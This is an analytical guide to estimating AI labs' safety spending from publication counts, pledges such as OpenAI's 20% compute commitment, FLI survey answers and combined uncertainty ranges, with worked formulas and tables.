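safety share of publications = weight of safety publications ÷ weight of all publications

### Collect the papers and credit them to a lab

The publications can come from a lab's website, preprint servers (where researchers post papers before peer review) or conferences. A website includes informal research posts that never become papers, but each company sets its own standard for what appears there. Conferences apply roughly the same standard to every lab and list all the papers they accept, which gives a reliable total. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used accepted papers and found that safety research grew from 34 papers (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Those figures describe the whole field, and much of what labs write never goes to a conference.

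Many papers have authors from several institutions. If a paper has ten authors, three of them at OpenAI, and the first author works at a university, OpenAI would get credit for one paper if every paper with an OpenAI author counts, for none if only first authors count, and for 0.3 if credit is divided equally among all authors.

Whether a company gets full credit for a co-authored paper or only a share of it affects the number of papers much more than the safety share. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. With full credit for every paper, five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had 383 papers on safety and reliability and 2,157 on other subjects, so the safety share was 15.1%. Dividing the credit among authors cut the two counts to 255 and 1,272 but raised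 the safety share only to 16.7%. The safety share could change more for a single lab that collaborates with universities mainly on safety.

It is easy to use the wrong total from the same study. Its table labels the 2,157 papers "All Generative AI", but the study's overall total of 9,439 papers is correct only if that group excludes the safety papers. Dividing 383 by 2,157 would therefore give too high a share, 17.8%.

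### Sort and weigh them

Strauss and colleagues filtered their papers in two stages. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "control" and "trust", which removed about half of the papers, and then a language model rejected about two-thirds of the rest. Using both filters loses more safety papers than using either one. If the keyword search finds 95% of safety papers and the model keeps 90% of those, the final list contains 85.5% of all safety papers. The keywords don't include "jailbreak", the usual term for a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, so the search misses a paper on jailbreaks unless its title or abstract contains one of the keywords.

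Their definition includes privacy, bias and the reliability of products already on sale. It is much closer to the broad definition than the narrow one, so their 15.1% should not be used as a narrow safety share.

The simplest weighting counts every publication once. Weighting by the number of authors is closer to staff costs, but a single report on a new model can then dominate the result. If a lab publishes 8 safety papers and 12 others, each by five people, its safety share is 40% under both methods. Adding a model report with 300 authors lowers the share to 38% by publication count and to 10% by author count. The 10% might be closer to how the staff spend their time, but some of the 300 may have worked on the model for only a few weeks, and others may be safety staff. It makes sense to calculate the share with and without such reports.

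### Counts of safety papers alone

The best-known count of labs' safety papers is the 2024 mapping study by Delaney and colleagues, which is now mainly of historical interest. It covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. The researchers searched the companies' websites, and a preprint server for papers with certain words in the title. They included papers that were on a company's website or whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation, then read titles and abstracts to decide which were relevant, which left 80.

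| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
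| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities on purpose | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple examples of faults such as deception, to study them | 1 |
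| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 |

The study did not count the companies' other papers, so it does not show what share of their research is about safety. Leaving out the human-feedback category, which includes mixed-purpose work, would reduce its total from 80 papers to 49.

Small faults in the search also made a large difference. The first version of the study, by Delaney and colleagues, included only 61 papers because a coding error had excluded relevant preprints, and the corrected total was 31% higher. A reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research then found that the study's data missed about half of it. Delaney and colleagues replied that most of the missing papers had none of the search keywords in the title and no link on the company's website. They decided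 not to add these papers because making additions for only one company would be inconsistent. That was reasonable for a comparison, but it left DeepMind's count too low.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, has a more recent count. The count includes only research relevant to extreme risks.

| Safety papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
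|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the entries up to July 2025, and the institute added the later ones, so the standard for inclusion may have changed. In *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, Stein-Perlman called his spreadsheet "currently unreliable" and wrote that he mostly ignored collaborations with outside researchers. He also wanted researchers to score the papers for quality, but gave up because he expected to have trouble finding scorers. These counts can't be turned into safety shares either.

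### Finke's study of three labs

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) counted labs' other publications as well. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He used a Google language model to estimate, from the title alone, the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a smooth curve to each company's safety share over time.

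The share rose for OpenAI, rose slightly for DeepMind, and fell for Anthropic in what he called a "very robust downwards trend". This surprised him because people in AI safety generally rank Anthropic first. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dated mostly from 2023, and that someone judging only current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

Rounding the probabilities can distort the share when a lab does a lot of mixed-purpose work. If a lab has 20 papers on human feedback and the model gives each a 40% probability of being about safety, rounding counts none of them as safety papers, while adding the probabilities counts eight.

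The OpenAI collection is also very small. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's language, collected about ten times as many items (424 web articles and 180 publications). It also suggests that OpenAI's public communications group many different concerns under "AI safety", so a model that reads only blog titles may label too many posts as safety research.

The three trends seem inconsistent with the Future of Life Institute's counts. Anthropic's safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025 while its safety share fell. DeepMind's safety papers fell from 13 to 9 while its share rose slightly. But the two sources cover different publications and don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's other posts may have increased faster than its safety research, as Finke suggested when he wrote that the people working on capabilities there might have become more vocal.

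### What readers objected to

One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the study had missed. The reader provided a list of 15 such posts, compiled with a language model. Finke accepted the criticism, said he would have to produce a second version, and published the model's classifications so that others could check them.

The missing blog could explain much of Anthropic's decline. Most of the 15 items date from 2025, so including them would raise the safety share at the later end of the curve. As a made-up example, if the study had 30 Anthropic posts for that year, 10 of them on safety, adding 12 missing safety posts would raise the year's share from 33% to 52%. Until someone repeats the analysis with both blogs, the decline is weak evidence that Anthropic's priorities changed.

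Another reader objected that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models. Labs can publish a biology paper without helping a rival build a better chatbot, so DeepMind's total includes many papers of a kind the other two labs rarely write. If 30 of its 233 papers were about safety and 120 were unrelated science, the safety share would be 13% of all its papers, or 27% if the unrelated science were excluded.

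The right figure for the safety share depends on the total you will multiply it by. A share of DeepMind's whole research budget should include papers by its scientists, because that budget covers their costs too, but a comparison with labs that work only on language models should leave those papers out. Strauss and colleagues used the narrower count, keeping only papers whose title or abstract contains terms such as "language model" or "transformer".

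The same reader thought published material could not answer the question at all, because labs publish little of the work that improves their best models. Finke replied that he had never worked at a lab but expected successful results to be published within about six months. If he is right, the published share would be out of date but otherwise sound.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, finds that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts, and that the most capable systems are the least transparent. A six-month delay in publication would not explain this withholding.

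### Sampling error

Even a complete list of a lab's posts is an imprecise guide to its underlying tendency to publish on safety, because the posts are few and depend partly on chance. A post may appear in January instead of December, or a project may fail and produce none.

If each publication has a probability *p* of being about safety, the variance for one publication is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent publications divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

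margin of error = *z* × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of publications) = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The multiplier *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval and 1.645 for a 90% interval. If 40% of 59 posts are about safety, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 59), or 6.4 percentage points. The margin of error is about 12 points at 95% and 10 points at 90%, so the 90% interval runs from roughly 30% to 50%. With the same share, the 90% margin would be about 9 points for Anthropic's 86 posts and 5 points for DeepMind's 233 papers.

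Measuring change over time is harder because it divides the posts into smaller groups. If Anthropic's 86 posts were split evenly between an early and a late period, with safety shares near 40% in both, the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 points. A fall from 45% to 35% could easily be chance. The true margins are somewhat wider because posts about the same project are not independent.

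### Classifier error

The quality of a classifier depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the fraction of safety publications that it correctly labels as safety. Specificity is the fraction of other publications that it correctly labels as something else. The observed share is the sum of the safety publications it catches and the others it mislabels:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

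Writing *o* for the observed share, *t* for the true share, *a* for sensitivity and *b* for specificity, this becomes *o* = *at* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*). Solving for the true share gives:

*t* = (*o* + *b* − 1) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

If a classifier labels 30% of publications as safety research, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, the true share is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.75, or about 27%. Out of 100 publications, the classifier correctly labels about 23 of the 27 on safety and mislabels about 7 of the other 73 as safety.

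With these error rates, the mistakes cancel when the true share is 40%. The observed share is too high when the true share is below 40% and too low when it is above. The correction can be large for a lab with little safety research. An observed share of 12% is corrected to less than 3%, because about four in five of the publications labelled as safety are mislabelled.

The estimator has to label some publications by hand to find the two rates. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 34 of 40 safety publications and 54 of 60 others, which gives the 85% and 90% above. The 90% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 84% to 96%, and that uncertainty alone means the corrected share could be from 20% to 32%. Finke's collection has only 378 items, few enough for two people to read all the abstracts and settle their disagreements. That would remove most of the classifier error, though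 reasonable readers would still disagree about mixed-purpose work.

### Selective publication

Suppose a lab publishes half of its safety projects but one in twenty of its capabilities projects. If 41 of its 1,000 projects were on safety, it would publish about 20 safety papers and 48 capabilities papers. Safety would make up about 30% of its publications but only 4% of its projects.

Let *q* be safety's share of projects, *s* the fraction of safety projects that the lab publishes, and *c* the fraction of its other projects that it publishes. Published safety work is then *qs* and other published work is (1 − *q*)*c*. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of safety to other publications, which also equals *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), where *t* is the true safety share of publications:

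*t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = [*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)] × (*s* ÷ *c*)

In words, the ratio of safety to other work among publications equals the same ratio among projects, multiplied by how much more readily the lab publishes safety work. Solving for safety's share of projects gives:

*q* = *tc* ÷ [*tc* + (1 − *t*)*s*]

In the example, *q* = (0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.015 ÷ 0.365, or 4.1%. Only the ratio between the two publication rates matters, so a lab that published all its safety projects and a tenth of its others would have the same *q*.

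| How much more often the lab publishes a safety project | Share of projects when 30% of publications are about safety |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 30% |
| Twice as often | 18% |
| 5 times | 8% |
| 10 times | 4% |
| 20 times | 2% |

Outsiders do not know this ratio for any lab. Labs have an obvious reason to keep capabilities research secret, while publishing safety research can attract staff and improve a company's reputation. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had focused on "releasing a steady stream of safety-oriented research".

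But labs also hold back some safety work. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former employees who say some of it stays unpublished, partly because of public relations, or faces long embargoes. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay private, because publishing it could help attackers. Finke reported that safety researchers he knew at DeepMind found it harder to get permission to publish. These restrictions lower *s* and bring the published share closer to the true one, though probably not enough to offset the secrecy around capabilities.

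Anthropic's 6% safety share of R&D compute allows a rough check on how much more often it publishes safety projects than other projects. If 40% of its publications were about safety (an illustrative figure) and safety also made up 6% of its projects, it would have to publish safety projects about 10 times as often. But safety projects usually need less compute. If each used half as much as other projects, they would make up about 11% of projects and the ratio would fall to about 5. A ratio between 5 and 10 is therefore a reasonable central guess for Anthropic, but there is no comparable check for other labs.

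If 30% of OpenAI's publications were about safety, applying that share to its 2025 R&D compute of $10.59 billion would give $3.2 billion. Divided among about 200 safety staff, that would be $16 million each, nearly seven times the company's average R&D compute per employee. The corrected share of 4.1% would give $435 million, or about $2.2 million each. Neither calculation allows for differences in compute between projects, but $16 million per person is hard to believe. If a lab publishes safety work more freely than its other research, the published share is best treated as an upper limit on safety's share of projects.

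### Which error is largest

The table starts from an observed share of 30% and applies each correction separately.

| Source of error | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 59 posts, 90% interval | 20–40% |
| Classifier | 85% sensitivity, 84–96% specificity | 20–32% |
| Selective publication | Safety projects published 2 to 20 times as often | 2–18% |

Selective publication is clearly the largest of the three. Collecting more posts would narrow the first range, and hand-labelling would narrow the second, but counting from outside cannot reveal what a lab did not publish. An estimator who makes both corrections should correct for classifier errors first, because they affect the published share. With the earlier values, this correction lowers the share from 30% to 27%, and a publication ratio of 10 then lowers it to 3.5%.

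Published safety shares are comparable across labs only if the labs have similar publication ratios, which is unlikely. If safety makes up 10% of projects at two labs, but one publishes safety work at five times the rate of other work and the other publishes both at the same rate, their published shares will be 36% and 10%. DeepMind's many science papers make it look more like the second lab, so its low published share is poor evidence that it does less safety research than OpenAI or Anthropic.

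A trend within one lab is more reliable, because a constant publication ratio affects the start and end equally. The size of the change still needs correcting. With a ratio of 10, an increase in safety's share of publications from 30% to 40% means its share of projects rose from about 4% to 6%.

The publication ratio can also change, so a lab that becomes more secretive may appear to care more about safety. If safety stays at 10% of projects and the lab keeps publishing half of them, but publishes only 5% of its other projects instead of 20%, the safety share of its publications rises from 22% to 53%. This may have happened at DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in its generative AI publications between 2023 and 2024, and cited reporting that it may have been withholding research for competitive reasons. If it cut other papers more than safety papers, its safety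 share would have risen even if its research had not changed.

A trend in the safety share is therefore informative only if the lab's publication policy stays roughly the same and the change is larger than the sampling error. Plotting the numbers of safety publications and other publications separately helps explain a rise. If the lab is publishing more safety work, its safety research may have grown, but if it is only publishing fewer other papers, it has probably just become more secretive.

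## Read pledges, interviews and survey answers

Executives sometimes put a number on their lab's safety work, and unlike an outsider counting papers, they can see the projects that the lab never publishes. Their numbers are rarely ready to use, however. Before entering one in an estimate, the estimator should settle four things:

- the total, if the number is a share (all compute, R&D compute, researchers, all employees)
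- the period, and whether the speaker is describing the past or promising something
- the kinds of work that count as safety
- what would show the statement to be false, and by what date.

A vague answer on any of these can change the result several-fold. At the invented lab with 1,000 research staff, 6% of the researchers work on safety under the narrow definition. An executive could truthfully tell a journalist that the share is a quarter by counting everyone who builds safeguard classifiers or trains models on human feedback.

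### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the most famous pledge of this kind on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years, for research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, were to lead the new superalignment team. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

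It was a large amount in July 2023, but the words "to date" fix the total at what OpenAI had secured by then. As the company adds chips, the same pledge becomes a smaller share of what it has:

share of compute in a later year = 20% ÷ growth in total compute since July 2023

The schedule is also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. The table shows all three versions, using invented figures for a company that starts with 100 units of compute and triples its total every year.

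| Year of the pledge | Total compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

So a company could fully keep a "20%" promise while spending 0.5% to 2% of its compute on it. If compute doubled each year instead of tripling, the range would be 1.3% to 5.3%. Tripling is not an extreme assumption, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's chip stock more than quadrupled in 2025 alone.

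The word "secured" is also ambiguous. If it includes chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the starting total could be much larger than the compute OpenAI was running in July 2023. If that total were 300 units rather than 100, every percentage in the table would triple, assuming the same growth in later years.

Press reports shortened the pledge, which made it look bigger. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of all the compute the company would have in that time. Under that reading, the company would have to give alignment 540 units in the fourth year of the example, compared with 20 under the most generous reading of the original wording.

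An estimator should therefore not use 20% as OpenAI's current safety share, even if the company kept its pledge. The most generous schedule in the table gives 2.2% of all compute in the third year, which ended in July 2026. If R&D took about the same share of OpenAI's compute as in 2025, that is 3% to 4% of R&D compute, well within the 1% to 6% range suggested earlier.

### What the team received

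After OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, Kahn reported that the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. His sources were half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team got a much smaller amount in the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reset every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but the sources said OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

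The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said the team's access to compute got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part. Another said the team had lacked compute from the start. This disagreement affects explanations of the shortage much more than estimates of its size.

None of the six sources gave the share that the team received, so the reports provide an upper limit but no central figure. Their accounts are also weaker evidence than six separate measurements, because they all knew the work of one small team, which had about 25 people left when it closed, and had probably heard about the same refusals. Still, so many people close to the team are unlikely to be wrong about whether it received a fifth of the company's 2023 compute.

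Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on who was supposed to get the compute. The announcement opens by introducing the new team and dedicating the 20% "to this effort". Further down, it dedicates the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and says the company expects many teams to contribute. If the compute was meant for the new team, OpenAI broke its promise when it closed the team after ten months. If it was meant for alignment work by any team, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver it, and would have had little to show by May 2024 if it had planned to do most of the work in the final year.

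In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what the percentage was (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). In a reply signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, OpenAI said it would continue to uphold the promise (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Because the senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, OpenAI could leave it out.

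In its reply, OpenAI also described a different promise, writing that it had always intended the commitment for safety work across the company and not for a specific team. Altman repeated this in a post on 1 August 2024, which NDTV quoted.

| Date | Speaker | 20% of what | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI's announcement | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment, mainly through the new team |
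| 22 July 2024 | Five senators | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research |
| 31 July 2024 | OpenAI's reply | Computing resources it had secured | AI safety across the company |
| 1 August 2024 | Altman | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company |

The change in the last column probably matters more than the argument about the team. In 2023 OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Under the 2024 wording, those existing efforts could count towards the 20%. If preference training and safeguard classifiers also count, a lab could reach a fifth of its 2023 compute without starting any new alignment experiments. The 2024 version is a promise about broad safety spending, so it is of little use to an estimator who uses the narrow definition.

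### Grants and funds for outsiders

Announced grants look easier to use because they come with a dollar amount. OpenAI listed several in its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 *AI Safety Index*. The largest is a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the company, to health and to technical solutions for what it calls AI resilience. On 24 March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of that within 12 months.

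The $25 billion has no stated end date or division between the two areas, so it cannot be turned into a yearly safety figure. The $1 billion has a deadline, but it covers both curing diseases and AI resilience, and resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. If resilience received between a tenth and a half of the money, and a third of that went to safety research, safety research would receive $33 million to $167 million in the year. Both fractions are guesses that published grants should eventually replace.

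This money also comes from the foundation, not the company whose research budget the estimator is dividing. It should have its own line, because adding it to the safety total without adding the foundation's spending to the overall total would inflate the safety share.

At the other end of the scale, OpenAI reported a $2 million grant budget for outside research on AI and mental health. The amount and purpose are clear, but the grants count as safety spending only under the broad definition. OpenAI also gives outside testers free credits to use its models, but does not state their value. When a lab does announce the value of such credits, it normally uses list prices. Anthropic's accounts, as calculated earlier, imply about 15 cents of compute per dollar of revenue. At that ratio, $1 million of credits would cost the lab roughly $150,000. Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their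 time, but its survey answers do not include the amounts.

### The AI Safety Index survey

The Future of Life Institute's survey is the only regular attempt to get staff numbers directly from the labs. The institute asks each company to list the teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, describe their work, and give the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers. It also asks companies to count each person only in their main team, which avoids double counting but leaves out people who do some safety work but whose main team is a different one.

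Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) responded to the survey in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Five of eight companies responded for the December 2025 edition (Fortune, 2025). Five of nine responded for the July 2026 edition; Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

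A company can respond to the survey without answering the staff question. The table shows how each company that has taken part at least once handled that question.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teams described, no number | Teams named, no number | Teams named, no number |
| Anthropic | No response to survey | Teams named, no number | Teams named, no number |
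| Google DeepMind | No response to survey | No number | No number |
| Meta | No response to survey | No response to survey | Teams named, no number |
| xAI | 4 | No number | No response to survey |
| Z.ai | "Company confidential" | 20–30 | 10 or more |

The labs with the largest safety teams have therefore never given a number. Z.ai's reported safety staff halved in about seven months, but the two figures cover different groups and could both be accurate with no change in staff. The December figure, from the Future of Life Institute survey, covers an evaluation team, a safety team and a post-training team. Post-training (tuning a model after its main training run) is largely mixed-purpose work. The 2026 figure covers one "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety. "10 or more" is also only a minimum.

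xAI's answer from July 2025 is the most useful in the series. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published it as three people in a team called "AI Safety Engineer" and one in "Product Safety". The team of three combined basic research with work on jailbreaks and safety classifiers, so the narrow count is three at most and probably lower. At the central loaded cost of $1.5 million, all four would cost $6 million a year. That would be xAI's whole technical safety payroll, unless people in other teams also spent part of their time on safety.

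Team lists without numbers are much less informative. OpenAI listed the same safety subteams and projects in July 2026 as in December 2025, plus the Preparedness team. Any of those groups could have doubled or halved in size between the two surveys without changing the list.

The published tables also need checking. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 edition, OpenAI's column contains an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that is identical to Google DeepMind's own answer, presumably because of a copying mistake. That answer is about model testing, but a similar mistake in the staff question could attribute one lab's headcount to another, so a surprising number is worth confirming with the company.

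### How much weight a statement deserves

The consequences of making a false statement vary greatly. In the United States, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its S-1 without proving that it meant to deceive them. They generally have to prove intent or recklessness if the statement was made in an interview. Lawyers and accountants also check an S-1 line by line, while an executive on a podcast may be answering from memory.

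Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer that the company spends "about a billion dollars a year" on safety. The rounding alone allows anything from $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion. If the speaker meant the broad definition, and a quarter of that spending were narrow safety research, as with the invented lab's staff, the narrow figure would be $125 million to $375 million. An S-1 would probably give the same figure with a reporting period and a definition of safety spending, and the estimator could use it almost unchanged.

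But legal risk also encourages companies to leave numbers out. Anthropic's filing gives precise compute costs because investors need them, but a general statement of commitment to safety carries little legal risk because it is almost impossible to prove false. An S-1 is therefore the best source for the totals in an estimate, while an interview may still be the only source for the safety share. The likely bias also differs, because a lab has reason to exaggerate its safety effort when talking to the public or to recruits, but not when selling shares.

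Sworn testimony would be stronger evidence than an interview or a survey answer, because lying under oath is a crime. Altman testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where a central issue was whether either man would put AI safety ahead of money and control, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Press accounts of a trial focus on the dispute, so the transcripts and exhibits would be worth searching for compute allocations and team sizes.

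Pledges deserve less weight than statements about the past, because a lab can break a promise without having lied when it made it. The 2026 index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally when their models approached certain danger limits. The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The weakened promises were about pausing, but the 20% case suggests that promises about resources are no firmer.

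A statement is more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests. xAI gained nothing by reporting four safety staff to an organisation that grades companies on safety. Kahn reported that OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, though Altman said the company had never done so. Leike and the anonymous sources therefore had something to lose by talking. But people who leave in anger may exaggerate, and anonymous sources do not risk their reputations if they are wrong.

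Other evidence can make a statement credible even when the company faces little legal liability for getting it wrong. Mentat's count of two or three safety staff at xAI is close to xAI's own figure of four, and the two support each other if Mentat did not take its count from the survey. OpenAI's company-wide 20% has no such support because neither its accounts nor its survey answers include a compute share. Specific statements are easier to check against other evidence. An outsider can test a claim of four staff by looking for a fifth, but "multiple teams" is compatible with almost any headcount.

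### What labs should spend is a separate question

Proposals for safety spending often appear beside estimates of it, and readers can easily confuse the two. Gan reports that in 2024 Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This is a recommendation and doesn't show what any lab spends. A third of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 would have been $6.4 billion, or about three-quarters of that budget excluding the payments to Microsoft.

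An estimate can still be compared with the proposal if both cover the same categories. "Safety and ethical use" is broader than safety research, so comparing the one-third target with a narrow estimate would exaggerate the shortfall. The target is also a share of a research budget in dollars, so it is not directly comparable with a share of compute or staff.

Gan also describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research. Gan's own model starts with 50% of compute going to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Gan assumed the 5% to illustrate the model. It is a share of all compute, and as a share of research compute alone it would be 9% (5 ÷ 55), higher than the 6% that Anthropic measured.

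## Combine the evidence and state the uncertainty

The next step is to combine the low and high values for each term of the spending identity into one total with a range. Multiplying the central values gives a total but no range. Multiplying all the low values, and then all the high ones, gives a range that is usually too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

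Multiplying best guesses can give a badly misleading answer. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), a paper on why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations, gives a toy example in which the best guess for every factor is 0.1 and the product is one in a billion. On those numbers, a galaxy without other civilisations looks almost impossible. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, the probability of an empty galaxy rises by more than 42 orders of magnitude, and finding one is no longer surprising. A safety estimate has fewer factors and a much smaller error, but giving only "$0.7 billion" would still hide a good chance that the figure is wrong by a factor of two.

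### How ranges multiply

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, so it is as likely to be more than twice its central value as less than half of it. A lognormal suits headcounts and costs, which cannot be negative and which outsiders tend to get wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. The centre of a lognormal range is the square root of low × high. For a range of 100 to 300 people, that is about 173, below the midpoint of 200. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty* uses this to test whether a lognormal fits a published interval. The fit is good if the published central value is close to that square root.

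Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. If the errors in the inputs are independent, their variances on the logarithmic scale add up. The width of a 90% interval on that scale is always 3.29 standard deviations, so the squared widths add up too:

L = ln(high ÷ low) for each input

L² of the product = L₁² + L₂² + L₃² + …

high ÷ low of the product = e^L

The low end of the interval is then the centre divided by the square root of that last ratio, and the high end is the centre multiplied by that square root. If two inputs each have a twofold range, their product has a 2.7-fold range. Multiplying the extremes would give a fourfold range.

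The formula gives about the same range as a published simulation by Epoch AI, which estimated Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI multiplied Google's chip stock (4.25 to 5.85 million H100-equivalents) by the fraction in operation (55% to 88%) and by DeepMind's share of those chips (32% to 67%). The squared log-ranges of these inputs are 0.10, 0.22 and 0.55, which add up to 0.87 and imply a 2.5-fold range. The simulation gave 1.01 to 2.55 million H100-equivalents, also a 2.5-fold range.

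Compilers of national greenhouse gas inventories have a similar problem, since they multiply an activity, such as the number of cows, by the emissions per unit. *Uncertainties* (Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019), the official guidance for those inventories, describes adding the squares of percentage errors as reasonably accurate for errors below about 30%. Most inputs to a safety estimate are less certain than that, so the formula above uses logarithms.

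Paciornik and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo simulation when errors are large or lopsided. A computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results is the 90% interval. According to Guesstimate's *Input Types*, the tool does this when a user types a range such as "100 to 300" into a cell, and one setting treats that range as a lognormal 90% interval.

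All the input ranges need the same confidence level. Paciornik and colleagues use 95% intervals. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending uses an 80% interval for some models, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. To convert to a 90% interval, the estimator multiplies L by 0.84 if the original is 95%, or by 1.28 if it is 80%. For example, a threefold range at 80% confidence becomes about fourfold at 90%.

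### Example A: a lab that discloses nothing

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. The staff and pay ranges roughly cover the headcounts and loaded costs discussed earlier for a large lab. The third input, total cost as a multiple of pay, is a guess that has to cover compute and payments to outsiders.

| Input | Low | High | Centre | High ÷ low | L | L² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff (FTE) | 100 | 300 | 173 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
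| Loaded cost ($ million a year) | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.32 | 3.6 | 1.27 | 1.62 |
| Total cost ÷ pay | 1.5 | 6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.39 | 1.92 |
| Safety spending ($ million a year) | 231 | 2,044 | 687 | 8.8 | 2.18 | 4.75 |

The central estimate of safety spending is about $0.69 billion, with a 90% interval from about $0.23 billion to $2.0 billion. There is roughly a 30% chance that the true figure is less than half or more than twice the central estimate.

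The average of the possible values is $0.86 billion, which is higher than the centre because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. The centre is the figure most likely to be close in percentage terms, but a total for several labs requires the averages, because adding the centres does not give the centre of the total.

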